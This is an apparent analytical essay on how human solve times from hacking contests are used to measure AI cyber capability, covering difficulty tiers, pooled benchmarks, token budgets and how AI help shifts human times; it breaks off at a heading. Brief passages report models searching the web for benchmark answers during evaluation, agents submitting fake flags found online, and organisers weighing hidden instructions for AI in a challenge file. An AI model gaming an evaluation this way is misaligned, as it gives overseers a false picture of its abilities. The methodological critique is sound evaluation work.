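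The student-run RITSEC contest of April 2026 banned using AI to solve challenges. *ritsec 2026* (2026), an account by the organiser in charge of challenges, explains that several puzzles were traps, meant to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and an AI almost no time. In one, the player had to notice that a web page's style sheet was imitating a computer processor, extract the program it ran and work out what it did. Many teams finished within ten minutes, so the organisers looked at their other answers. An evaluator who added this puzzle to a task suite as 25 minutes of human work would overstate what models can do, because its author designed it to be quick for AI.

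Other organisers instead try to make challenges harder for AI. Apvrille and Cauquil, in *Chain of Thought F***s everybody*, describe Ph0wn, held in March 2026, as one of the first contests to experiment with this. *CTFs and AI* lists methods that organisers used or considered that year, including puzzles that require handling a physical device, machines cut off from any network, protocols with little documentation, and false leads that slow AI down. Some of these would barely affect a person's solve time, but missing documentation would probably lengthen it. *CTFs and AI* also says RITSEC hid instructions for AI inside a challenge file, but *ritsec 2026* says the organisers decided against it, so such second-hand accounts need checking.

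The tasks in a tier can change even when no one intends to make it harder. ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) reports that a long-running contest for high-school and undergraduate teams introduced challenges involving AI agents. A tier based on audience would stay the same, even though it now includes new kinds of tasks.

These accounts are better evidence that the kinds of challenges are changing than that "medium" has become harder. None compares ratings of the same challenge from two different years, which would be needed to measure the shift. Results from Hack The Box contests also don't show challenges getting harder faster than players improve. Two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026, according to Help Net Security, which cautions that the selection of challenges also changed.

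### Tasks chosen by AI success

Palisade Research went further and used AI results to set the difficulty. For its first contest in March 2025, Petrov and Volkov ran one of their own agents on older tasks in the style of Hack The Box and aimed for a level at which it would solve about half of the contest tasks. In the contest, that agent solved 14 of the 20 tasks. If its true success rate had been 50%, it would have solved at least that many about one time in seventeen, so the organisers may have been slightly unlucky or set the level a little too low. They misjudged the other entrants by much more, since four of the seven agents solved 19.

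This was a reasonable way for a pilot event to avoid scores near 0 or 100%. But if organisers reset the difficulty every year so that a current agent solves half the tasks, each year's agent will score about 50% however much AI improves, and the scores will be useless for measuring progress.

Choosing tasks this way can also bias suites that have human solve times. If an evaluator keeps only the tasks that today's models fail, the remaining tasks will be unusually hard for AI given how long they take people. A model's horizon will then be shorter on that suite than on an unselected one, even if every human time is correct.

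### How much error a coarse tier can absorb

The best argument for tiers is that they are only meant to be rough. If an evaluator estimated 40 minutes for a task and the right figure was 60, the task was probably medium either way.

Cybench's times allow a rough test of this argument because they span a factor of 747 and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, all 40 labels in minutes would be wrong, and so would any horizon based on them. If an evaluator had divided the range into three equally wide tiers on that scale, each covering a factor of nine, only about 21% of tasks would be in the wrong tier. With five tiers, each covering a factor of just under four, about 42% would be. Coarse tiers therefore reduce the effect of timing errors, but a five-level scale like CAIBench's does so less than a three-level one.

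Wide tiers make progress harder to see. A ninefold range in task time covers a little over three doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time from the Lyptus study. Evaluators can still see progress within a tier by tracking the success rate, as AISI does, but that rate depends on which tasks fill the tier. If "medium" runs from 15 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, the model from the invented suite described earlier, which has a 50% horizon of one hour, scores 80% on a medium tier made up of 15-minute tasks and 33% on one made up of 2-hour tasks.

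Coarse tiers also handle scattered errors better than errors in the same direction. When raters place some tasks too high and others too low, the effects on the success rate partly cancel. In the comparison between Glacier and Sekai, every tier is off in the same direction, so averaging over more tasks doesn't help.

Errors in assigning tiers matter most when a claim depends on a single task. AISI's milestone for 2025 was the first completion of any expert-level task. If raters had mistakenly put one practitioner task in the expert tier, that error alone could have led AISI to record the milestone too early. By contrast, one wrong solve time among a hundred would barely have changed a fitted time horizon.

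## Putting several task collections on one time scale

A chart that runs from 2019 to 2026 needs tasks that GPT-2 could sometimes do and tasks that today's best models sometimes fail. Cybench lacks the first kind, since even its quickest task, which took the fastest human team two minutes, is far beyond GPT-2. Evaluators therefore have to add shorter tasks from other collections, which have different human records or none. According to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), CTF collections such as Cybench and NYU CTF Bench compare AI with people through first solve times and team scores, while BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, relies on dollar amounts. Evaluators have to convert all of these records into minutes before they can put the collections on one time scale.

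### Five collections on one axis

Peters, a software engineer who ran his July 2025 study as a hobby project, put 552 tasks on one scale.

| Collection | Tasks | Type of task | Human time | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | Short terminal commands, written for the study | 1 to 30 s | Estimates, with some tasks timed by hand for reference |
| NL2Bash | 162 | Turning a request in English into a command | 4 s to 4 min | Estimates with AI help |
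| InterCode-CTF | 100 | Beginner CTF challenges | 10 s to 10 min | Estimates with AI help |
| NYU CTF | 50 | University CTF challenges, 2011 to 2023 | 2 min to 6 h | Estimates with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | International CTF challenges | 2 min to 25 h | First solve times |

Only 7% of the tasks have times from real competitions. Peters had hoped to collect submission logs from old contest websites, but most of the pages were missing or inaccessible, and the creators of the CTF collections didn't reply. For NL2Bash, he estimated some times himself, asked Claude Opus 4 to estimate others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. He did the same for the beginner and university challenges, using Cybench tasks as reference points. He relied more on AI for longer, more complex tasks because he had no professional background in security. His estimates for the hardest university challenges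 are therefore probably the least certain.

Using Cybench as the reference links the three CTF collections, so if first solve times run short, the 150 estimated CTF times will tend to run short as well. The times for terminal commands have a separate origin. CyBashBench contains only commands that security experts would use often, because practice makes people fast at such small tasks. A five-second label therefore represents the time of one fluent person at a keyboard, while a five-hour label represents the time of the fastest of several hundred teams. The pooled scale switches reference groups somewhere between ten seconds and four minutes, where the commands and the beginner CTFs overlap.

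### Why the curve can't separate length from format

The limits in the table show which collections can contribute tasks of a given length.

| Human time | Collections that can have tasks in this range |
|---|---|
| Under 4 s | CyBashBench |
| 4 to 10 s | CyBashBench, NL2Bash |
| 10 to 30 s | CyBashBench, NL2Bash, InterCode-CTF |
| 30 s to 2 min | NL2Bash, InterCode-CTF |
| 2 to 4 min | NL2Bash, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF, Cybench |
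| 4 to 10 min | InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF, Cybench |
| 10 min to 6 h | NYU CTF, Cybench |
| Over 6 h | Cybench |

Terminal commands and Cybench challenges overlap in task time only between two and four minutes, where the longest commands and the quickest challenges fall. Everywhere else, moving to longer tasks also means changing the task format and the way the time is set.

Scoring also differs between the collections. When the answer is a command, another AI model judges whether it would do the same thing as the correct one. Some CyBashBench questions offer four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A CTF challenge requires the exact flag. Peters also limited tool calls (actions such as running a command) to 15 on each beginner challenge and 25 on each university or Cybench challenge.

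In a hypothetical example, a suite has 100 terminal commands labelled 1 minute and 100 CTF challenges labelled 10 minutes. A model solves 80 of the commands and 30 of the challenges. At least three explanations fit these results.

| Explanation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Models find longer tasks harder, and nothing else differs | 4.2 min |
| The CTF labels come from elite teams, and ordinary experts would need 30 minutes | 8.3 min |
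| Models find CTFs harder than commands of the same length | 16 min on commands, 1.8 min on CTFs |

In the first two rows, the standard logistic curve passes exactly through both success rates. The third row assumes that success falls more gently with length (*β* = 0.5). The model would then solve 56% of 10-minute commands, and the format would account for the further drop to 30%. If so, the pooled horizon of 4.2 minutes does not describe the model's ability on either kind of task.

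A good fit doesn't help an evaluator choose between the rows, because explanations that predict the same successes fit equally well. Peters reports McFadden pseudo-R² values of 0.25 to 0.40 for his curves, which usually count as good. This statistic measures how much better a curve predicts successes than a constant success rate would. To choose between the explanations, an evaluator needs commands and CTF challenges of equal length, timed in the same way. NL2Bash and InterCode-CTF overlap between ten seconds and four minutes, but their times are estimates from different reference points. If a model did worse on the CTFs in that range, either the format or the time labels could be the cause.

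Exposure to published solutions also varies between collections. The university challenges go back to 2011, and players often publish write-ups after a contest. Peters considers it nearly certain that models saw many of his tasks in training. Before he restricted their network access, he also caught models searching the web for solutions several times. He cites analyses in which such exposure raised scores by up to 14 percentage points on some tasks and had no effect on others. If *β* is 1, raising the success rate at the horizon from 50% to 64% would make the horizon about 1.8 times as long.

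Benchmarks can also be pooled without human times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index based on models' scores. On that index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview is around seven months ahead of the trend. The index requires no estimates of how long tasks take people, but it can't express a model's ability in hours of human work.

### The successor study

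Peters acknowledged several of these problems when he and Jack Payne began to extend the work in late 2025. All the longer tasks had come from CTFs, which he called a narrow slice of real offensive work. They planned to run each model three to five times per task instead of once, and to add two collections based on real software flaws. CVE-Bench covers flaws in web applications. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent receives the code and a description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. No contest teams raced to solve these tasks, so they have no first solve times.

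The extension became the 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of Peters's work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists seven collections, the original five plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym. The Decoder reports 291 tasks in total. If that is right, Lyptus used about half as many tasks as the first study, even though it drew on more collections.

Ten offensive security professionals took part, and Clark describes the human times as estimates that they calibrated. This is a clear improvement on a software engineer's guesses, but it probably doesn't amount to a full set of timed baselines. Peters puts spending on the experts at about $10,000, or $34 per task, on the Manifund page for one of his grants, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. If the experts charged $100 an hour, that would pay for about 20 minutes per task, far too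 little for them to complete many tasks of three hours or more. Most of the labels for the longer tasks are therefore likely to be expert judgements rather than measured times.

Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours. Clark quotes Lyptus as placing both models above the two trend lines.

### Five months or 9.8

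Peters's five-month doubling time covers models from November 2019 to June 2025, so it is better compared with Lyptus's 9.8 months than with the 5.7 months. The two studies use the same basic method and share several models and five task collections, yet their long-run doubling times differ by a factor of almost two.

Both studies tested GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The known figures and trend lines allow a rough comparison at each end of the period.

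| | Peters, July 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2019 | About 5 months | 9.8 months |
| GPT-2 | Under 0.2 s, going by the trend | 30 s |
| Leading models of mid-2025 | 6 min | Roughly 35 to 75 min, going by the trend |
| Leading models of early 2026 | Not tested | 3.1 to 3.2 h |

The 30 seconds for GPT-2 comes from a chart caption in The Decoder. The first study's value for GPT-2 is extrapolated from its trend. At one doubling every five months, the 67 months from GPT-2 to mid-2025 contain 13.4 doublings, a factor of about 11,000. Dividing six minutes by that gives 0.03 seconds. Even a doubling time of six months would give only 0.16 seconds. The Lyptus study's mid-2025 value is extrapolated back eight months from early 2026, at one doubling every 5.7 months. Starting from 3.2 hours gives about 73 minutes. Starting from half that, to allow for the newest models being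 above the trend line, gives about 36 minutes.

The later study's horizons are roughly six to twelve times as long for the models of 2025, but nearly 200 times as long or more for GPT-2. Because the increase is so much larger for the older model, the trend is flatter and the doubling time is much longer. New labels that lengthened every task by the same factor would have raised the trend without changing its slope.

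New labels alone can't plausibly explain the change for GPT-2, because a one-second command would have to be relabeled as taking three minutes or more. The change may be partly because GPT-2's horizon in the first study was shorter than the shortest task, so it had to be extrapolated from the curve. A model that solves 10% of one-second tasks has a horizon of 0.11 seconds if *β* is 1 and 0.012 seconds if *β* is 0.5. Small changes in the prompts, the grading or the choice of commands could therefore change GPT-2's horizon a lot. The automatic zeros that the first study gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 on CTF tasks also affect the steepness of their curves.

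The speed-up in the Lyptus results may partly reflect how the tasks were labelled. Extrapolating back from about three hours at 5.7 months per doubling gives the models of early 2024 a time horizon of around ten minutes or less. Under Peters's original labels, the longest terminal commands take four minutes and the longest beginner CTFs take ten. If Lyptus's new labels left those boundaries in roughly the same place, the trend steepens around the point where the tasks change from commands and beginner puzzles to harder CTFs and real flaws. If the labels before and after that point are inconsistent, progress could look faster or slower from then on. Some of the speed-up is probably real, since METR's software horizons also began to grow faster around then, but the pooled hacking data can't show how much.

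### The effect of a token budget

Lyptus also ran one test that kept the labels fixed and varied the amount of computing. Evaluators often cap the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model may use on a task. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million.

That is a 3.4-fold increase, or almost two doublings. At the 5.7-month rate, the effect of the larger budget equaled about ten months of AI progress. An evaluator who tested one year's models at two million tokens and the next year's at ten million would find nearly twice as many doublings in that year as with a fixed budget, even if the human times were perfect.

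This result clearly shows that the researchers underestimated the level of AI capability. According to The Decoder, they also take it as a sign that they are still underestimating the rate of progress, but a test of one model can't establish that. If every model in the study improved by the same factor of 3.4 with the larger budget, all the points on the chart would rise together and the doubling time would stay at 5.7 months. The rate would be faster only if newer models gained more than older ones, which is plausible because a weak model may spend extra tokens repeating the same mistakes.

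AISI caps its own tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A fixed cap is sensible for a single chart, as long as readers don't treat the horizon as a limit on what an attacker with more money could achieve. Charts from different evaluators can also disagree because the evaluators chose different caps, even if their tasks and labels are identical.

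### Six minutes or an hour

Labels, tasks and computing effort all affected two results from the spring and summer of 2025. Petrov and Volkov found that AI agents at a Hack The Box contest could solve challenges that took people about an hour. Two months later, Peters reported that the best models he tested could solve tasks that took people six minutes.

| | Petrov and Volkov | Peters |
|---|---|---|
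| Labels | Times of leading human teams, from first access | First solve times, and estimates based mainly on them |
| Tasks | One contest, Cyber Apocalypse 2025 | Five collections |
| Agents | Built by the contest's entrants | One standard agent for all CTFs, with at most 25 tool calls |
| Attempts | Agents could try again during the contest | One per task |
| Newest models | March 2025 or earlier | June 2025 |

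Newer models can't explain the gap, because the study with the newer ones found the shorter horizon. The difficulty of hacking in general can't explain it either, because both results are for hacking. Peters raised that difficulty to explain a different gap, between his result and METR's hour-long horizon for software, which was ten times as long. He suggested that hacking might suit models less well than programming, because it involves long searches with little feedback and a single mistake can break an attack.

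Peters's other explanation for the METR gap was that he relied on elite teams' times. He told a reader on the forum LessWrong that this "could be a significant contributor" to his low figures. It also applies to the gap with Petrov and Volkov, but probably explains only part of it. In the lognormal model used earlier, the median time among the fastest 1% of teams is about two to three times the fastest team's time. If Petrov and Volkov used that kind of median, their labels would be longer than first solve times by the same factor, which could approach five with a wider spread between teams (*σ* = 1.5).

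Labels could explain the whole gap only if all of Peters's times were about ten times too short. Cybench's longest task would then represent about 250 hours of work, more than six working weeks. A large team working in parallel might put in that many hours within a day, but it is hard to believe that every label is that far off.

Repeated attempts could matter even more. If an agent gets five independent tries at a task, it needs only a 13% chance of success on each to have a 50% chance overall. When *β* is 1, a model's success rate falls to 13% on tasks 6.7 times as long as its horizon, so five tries would turn a six-minute horizon into a 40-minute one. A model that lacks necessary knowledge will keep failing, which means real attempts aren't independent and 40 minutes is an upper estimate for five tries. The cap of 25 tool calls probably shortened the horizon further. Lyptus's token test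 supports this, though its results for a 2026 model may not apply to 2025 models.

The choice of tasks alone might explain the difference between Petrov and Volkov's results and Peters's. In the 2024 Cybench results, models did far better on Hack The Box tasks than on other contests' tasks with similar first solve times. With *β* set to 1, that gap corresponds to a horizon about twelve times as long on the Hack The Box tasks, though this estimate is based on only nine tasks. The gap could matter here because Petrov and Volkov used only Hack The Box challenges, whereas most of Peters's CTF tasks came from elsewhere.

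Together, these effects could easily produce much more than a tenfold gap, so some of them must overlap or be smaller than estimated. We can't tell which from the two headline figures. The Lyptus trend implies 35 to 75 minutes, which is closer to the one-hour figure than to the six-minute one. But Lyptus changed the tasks and computing budget as well as the labels, so this agreement doesn't show that the one-hour figure was right or that better labels closed the gap.

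The effect of the labels is the easiest to isolate with existing data. Peters published his evaluation logs, and Lyptus published its data. Someone could take the tasks that both studies used, keep each model's original successes and failures, replace the old human times with the new ones and refit the curves. Any change in the horizons would come from the labels. Comparing the two studies' results for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on those tasks would give the combined effect of the agents, budgets and attempts. To separate the choice of tasks from the choice of agent in Petrov and Volkov's result, someone would need to run one agent on both the Cyber Apocalypse 2025 challenges and the Cybench tasks, with the same limits on each.

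## How human solve times move with tools, practice and AI assistance

A solve-time label can become inaccurate within a few years, because people may learn to solve the same task faster. Measuring this drift directly would require two equally skilled groups to attempt the same challenge several years apart. Contest organisers publish new challenges every year, so their records reflect changes in both the players and the puzzles. The records can still show roughly how large the drift might be and when it may have sped up.

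### Why an unchanged task gets quicker

Better tools let players skip steps. In a reverse-engineering challenge, players often receive a program as machine code, which they can read one instruction at a time or feed to a decompiler, which turns it back into something like source code. The leading decompiler used to be an expensive commercial product. The US National Security Agency then released Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering framework with a decompiler. *HELIOS* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decompilation, dates the release to 2019. Professional teams could already afford a decompiler, so Ghidra probably shortened ordinary players' times more than first solve times. It would have made no difference to most web challenges.

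Once players have posted write-ups, a trick that took hours to work out can take minutes to recognise. Practice sites also help turn new techniques into routine ones. Carnegie Mellon University's student contest, picoCTF, has kept its library open all year since late 2020, and players have recorded over 10.7 million solves on its 561 problems.

AI assistants do some or all of the work, from explaining an error message to solving the whole challenge. A hypothetical reverse-engineering challenge from 2018 illustrates how tools, practice and AI assistance could together change an experienced player's solve time.

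| | Reading the program | Finding the trick | Writing the solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2018 | 90 min | 60 min | 30 min | 3 h |
| With a free decompiler | 30 min | 60 min | 30 min | 2 h |
| After write-ups of the trick appear | 30 min | 10 min | 30 min | 1 h 10 min |
| With an AI that writes the code | 30 min | 10 min | 5 min | 45 min |

By the last row, the original label is four times the actual solve time. The decompiler would not have sped up a web challenge that also took three hours in 2018, so two tasks that start with the same label can end up with different solve times.

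### First solves on Hack The Box since 2017

The longest record of solve times covers Hack The Box's "machines", deliberately vulnerable computers on which players first gain access as an ordinary user and then take full control. *The Death of the CTF*, a white paper that Security Boulevard republished in March 2026, analyses first solve times for 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. Its timestamps come from write-ups by the blogger 0xdf, not from Hack The Box's own logs.

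The time to full control fell by about 16.5% a year, which halves it roughly every four years. If solve times for unchanged tasks fell at that rate, a task labelled 60 minutes in 2019 would take about 17 minutes in 2026. But release date accounts for only 12% of the variation in the logarithm of the times, so the trend poorly predicts the time for any single machine. The analysis also compares median times before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

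| Tier | Full control, before | Full control, after | Change | Change in time to foothold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 min | 29 min | −47% | −41% |
| Medium | 1 h 46 min | 1 h 13 min | −32% | −28% |
| Hard | 4 h 21 min | 3 h 11 min | −27% | +4% |
| Insane | 15 h 27 min | 5 h 3 min | −67% | −22% |

The two foothold changes on hard and insane machines are not statistically significant, and only 15 insane machines came out after ChatGPT.

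The author concludes that AI best explains the data, but acknowledges that timestamps can't show how anyone solved a machine. The case for AI is weaker than the article suggests. The midpoints of the earlier and later periods are about 4.3 years apart, and a steady decline of 16.5% a year would cut solve times by about 54% over that gap. Times fell by less than that in three of the four tiers, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't show that anything changed when ChatGPT appeared.

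Growth in the number of players could alone produce most of the differences between tiers in the table, if teams vary more on some tiers than on others. The article dismisses this explanation because more competitors should speed up all tiers about equally, whereas it says the falls grow with difficulty. The falls are 47%, 32%, 27% and 67% from easiest to hardest, so they don't grow steadily. Growth also shouldn't affect all tiers equally. In the lognormal model used earlier, increasing a field of 831 tenfold cuts the first solve time by 27% if the spread *σ* is 0.5, by 46% if it is 1 and by 61% if it is 1.5. Hack The Box was a new site in 2017 and now has more than 4.3 million members, though the dataset doesn't include how many of them tried each machine.

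Write-ups are also hard to rule out as a cause of the shorter solve times. The author argues against this explanation because write-ups should mainly speed up the foothold, whereas the step from foothold to full control shortened more. But that step often involves checking a computer against a list of known misconfigurations, which write-ups and scanning scripts help with too. Times also fell more on Windows machines (by 61% on the medium tier, against 12% for Linux). The author suggests this is because attacks on Windows are well documented and repeatable, but that would help a well-read human as well as an AI.

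The data are good evidence that first solves got faster, but weak evidence about why. They also suggest that solve times changed more for easy machines than for hard ones. The fastest foothold on a hard machine took about 107 minutes before ChatGPT's release and 111 minutes after it, so a time label for that kind of task may have needed no correction, while a label for an easy machine became almost double the new solve time.

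### A sudden break at picoCTF

The change in picoCTF was much sharper. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, analysed six years of the contest's logs. The median first solve time on hard challenges fell from about 40 minutes in both 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The share of the field that solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to more than 18%. Teams ranked 6th to 50th solved 71–92% of the hard challenges in earlier years and all of them in 2026, when the top 50 teams finished with identical scores.

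Newcomers improved just as abruptly. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 20% and 26% of active first-time entrants solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026, nearly half did. (An expanded beginner track raised the 2022 figure.) The stable results from the early years suggest that better tools and more practice problems had not made newcomers much stronger relative to the challenges. Harder challenges may have hidden some improvement, but their difficulty would have had to rise at about the same rate as players' skill.

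Kearns and colleagues consider three explanations other than AI, including leaked answers and easier challenges. They argue persuasively that leaked answers normally produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams, whereas in 2026 the strongest teams solved new challenges within minutes of the opening. Their claim that the challenges were as hard as before is less secure. They base it on the challenges' use of types of flaw that had once taken days to exploit, but they give no independent rating of difficulty. The yearly median solve time had already ranged from 40 to 340 minutes between 2021 and 2025, so the selection of challenges may affect it a great deal.

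Kearns and colleagues' argument against an influx of stronger players doesn't work. Of the people who returned for a second contest before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. The researchers reason that a more talented field would have improved across the board. But a percentile is a rank against everyone else, so strong newcomers would push returning players down even if their skills had improved.

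A larger field can't explain the change either. Under the lognormal model with a spread of 1, more teams alone would cut the first solve time from 40 minutes to 5 only if the field had grown from about nine teams to the 2,978 that entered in 2026. AI remains the most plausible main cause, because speed, solve rates and newcomers' results all jumped at the same time. The platform doesn't record what tools people use, but some entrants who contested their disqualifications told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on other websites and submitted them without anyone checking.

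### Hack The Box's company contest

Hack The Box also runs an annual contest for companies' security teams. Its figures show a fall over the same years, but with different timing.

| Year | Median recorded solve, from event start | Teams that solved everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,564 min (26.1 h) | 2 |
| 2025 | 978 min (16.3 h) | 3 |
| 2026 | 827 min (13.8 h) | 15 |

The company contest's median fell by 37% between 2024 and 2025 but by only 15% the following year. At picoCTF, the first solve time hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, then fell sharply in 2026. If more capable AI were driving both declines, the company contest's median should also have fallen most in 2026.

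Hack The Box cautions that the number and mix of challenges, the competitors, their preparation and their tools all changed over the three years, and that the data can't isolate a cause. Yet beside the same chart, it says the fall occurred "across a comparable mix of challenge difficulty". Both statements could be true if the proportions of easy and hard challenges stayed similar while the challenges themselves changed, but the company gives no breakdown to check this. It also sells training for security staff and AI agents, so it benefits from its conclusion that AI makes skilled people faster without replacing them, and its explanation therefore warrants more caution than its timestamps.

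Minutes from the start of an event wouldn't measure effort per task, even if the challenges were perfectly matched. Suppose a player needs an hour for every challenge and can solve ten, one after another. The median solve comes 5.5 hours into the event. By the next year the player has learned to solve ten more, also at an hour each, so the median rises to 10.5 hours even though the effort per task is the same. If a teammate joins and they divide the twenty challenges between them, the median drops back to about 5.5 hours, again with no change in effort per task.

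The rise in full completions from 3 to 15 suggests that some teams were adding solves this way in 2026. If those solves came late in the event, the median understates how much faster the teams became. If teams started earlier, had more members or faced fewer challenges, the median would overstate it. The 47% fall over the three years is therefore not an estimate of drift in any task's solve time.

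### The NeuroGrid comparison

Giving human-only teams and AI-agent teams the same challenges at the same time removes the differences between years. Hack The Box did this in November 2025 with NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest of 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge.

| Group | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
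|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

Casual entrants account for much of the 3.2 ratio. Only 441 of the 958 human-only teams solved anything, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the set and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing raises the ratio to about 2.7. The remaining gap between 2.7 and 3.2 probably arises because Hack The Box calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages them. A hard challenge that very few human-only teams solved can have a huge ratio, and it counts as much as any other.

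Speed is harder to interpret because Hack The Box compares median times among only the teams that solved each challenge, so AI can change which teams are compared as well as how fast they are. For example, suppose three out of ten teams solve a challenge without AI, in 1, 2 and 3 hours. With AI, those three take half as long, and four more teams finish in 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours. The median is 2 hours both times, although AI has helped all seven teams. This could be why the measured advantage is so small across the whole field and so large at the top, where most teams finish anyway. A difficulty label based on the median solver can therefore stay the same even when AI greatly reduces the time each team needs.

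Whether AI teams were faster or slower overall depends on the choice of average. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that, across all solving teams, AI teams were slightly slower on average, whereas by the median they were 43% faster. Both can be true if a minority of AI teams took very long. The fourfold advantage among leading teams is based on few entrants. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each side separately, it compared about six AI teams with 48 human-only ones.

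Teams in NeuroGrid chose whether to compete with or without AI, so it was not the controlled comparison Hack The Box calls it. A controlled experiment would have assigned similar teams to each side at random. People who enter the AI side are likely to be keen on automation, and some had built their own agents. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes splitting the 36 challenges between six machines at the start and leaving an agent to work on them. The agent solved eight in that first phase, using a free model. This was closer to testing a program than to giving a security team an assistant, even though Hack The Box describes the whole AI side as having humans in the loop.

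NeuroGrid therefore can't show how much faster a given human-only team would have been with AI. It does show that by late 2025, a contest open to both human-only teams and teams using AI could produce very different solve times for the same task, especially among the leading teams, which set the first solve times.

### Chatbots, agents and the people using them

Studies of individual people suggest that the form of AI help matters as much as whether they have any. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the RAND study mentioned earlier, in which 2025 chatbots gave participants no statistically significant advantage and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. RAND researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, with two 2026 models. It solved each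 one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung.

A comparison of the same tasks in 2025 and 2026 is the closest available approach to measuring drift directly. A challenge that most people couldn't finish in eight hours with AI help in 2025 took less than an hour with AI help in 2026. However, the researchers didn't recruit new participants for the second test, so the later times are those of a lightly supervised agent. One model also used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which would have made its time too short.

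*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The participants had a chat assistant, and four autonomous agents using the same models attempted the challenges separately. The best agent, which had up to three attempts at each challenge, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, enough for second place. Its speed advantage partly reflects the breaks and other activities included in the human teams' times.

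Participants most often pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant for a solution, although most had expected to work with it by trial and error. They usually ran the commands it suggested without examining them. The median time between a suggestion and the participant's reply with the output was 23 seconds. A solve time from such a session includes little human analysis, even though a person typed every command.

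Participants experienced with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little AI experience. Most participants who knew little about CTFs but a lot about AI solved several challenges, while 85% of those who knew little about either solved at most one. The study had no group without AI, so these figures don't measure how much time the assistant saved. But they show that years of security experience are no longer enough to define a reference group, because two testers with the same professional background might now produce very different labels if one is better at using AI.

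AI help also changes how challenges rank by difficulty. In the same contest, 51% of human teams solved one cryptography challenge, compared with 75% of the agents. Across reverse engineering challenges, the agents' solve rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the human teams'. If people give agents the work that agents do best, solve times will fall further for cryptography than for reverse engineering, and no single yearly correction will fit both.

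A faster solve may also involve less understanding. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) describes a study by Basque and colleagues of 48 people who reverse-engineered programs with an AI model's help. The researchers divided each person's score for understanding the program by the time taken, and this rate separated self-described experts from novices. A flag and a timestamp show how long a solve took, but not how well the solver understood the program. If AI users practise less, their unaided times could get longer even as contest times get shorter.

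### Players' accounts and the measurements

Some leading players think open contests no longer measure human skill. *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 2026), by a player who competed with a top international team until the end of 2025, reports that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, a single prompt could solve many medium challenges but not most hard ones. By its account, agents using Claude Opus 4.5 could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. Teams could start an agent on every challenge automatically, wait an hour and then work on whatever was left.

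The early part of this account is hard to confirm. Solving medium challenges a little faster would barely show in picoCTF's results for hard challenges, and the decline on Hack The Box machines began long before GPT-4. The later part fits the measurements better. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 within days of NeuroGrid's end, and both the collapse in picoCTF's first solve times and RAND's results with agents followed in 2026. The best human team's clean sweep at NeuroGrid doesn't contradict the essay, because the contest came before the change it describes.

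The essay gives no solve times, and its writer is mourning a hobby he loved, so his estimates of how many challenges agents can solve may be too high. @IT (2026) reports a more specific example from Satoki Tsuji, a Japanese competitor. He says that a South Korean team won the qualifying round of the Codegate contest by running many AI agents in parallel, and that he would have expected it to finish around 20th without AI. His own team came second, also with AI. The estimate of 20th is his judgement, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much AI helped in a contest where his team did well.

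Solve-time labels also rarely record how much solvers spend on computing. Tsuji's team runs 100 to 200 agents at once, and he considers $2,000 a month too little for serious parallel work. A first solve time from such a contest depends on the winner's computing budget, just as an AI model's time horizon depends on how many tokens it may use.

The essay also describes strong teams playing less or leaving, which is another problem for labels. If the fastest human players leave, first solve times could lengthen. Times could also stay stable because AI users take those players' place at the top, and an evaluator might then wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

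### When contest times stop being unaided human times

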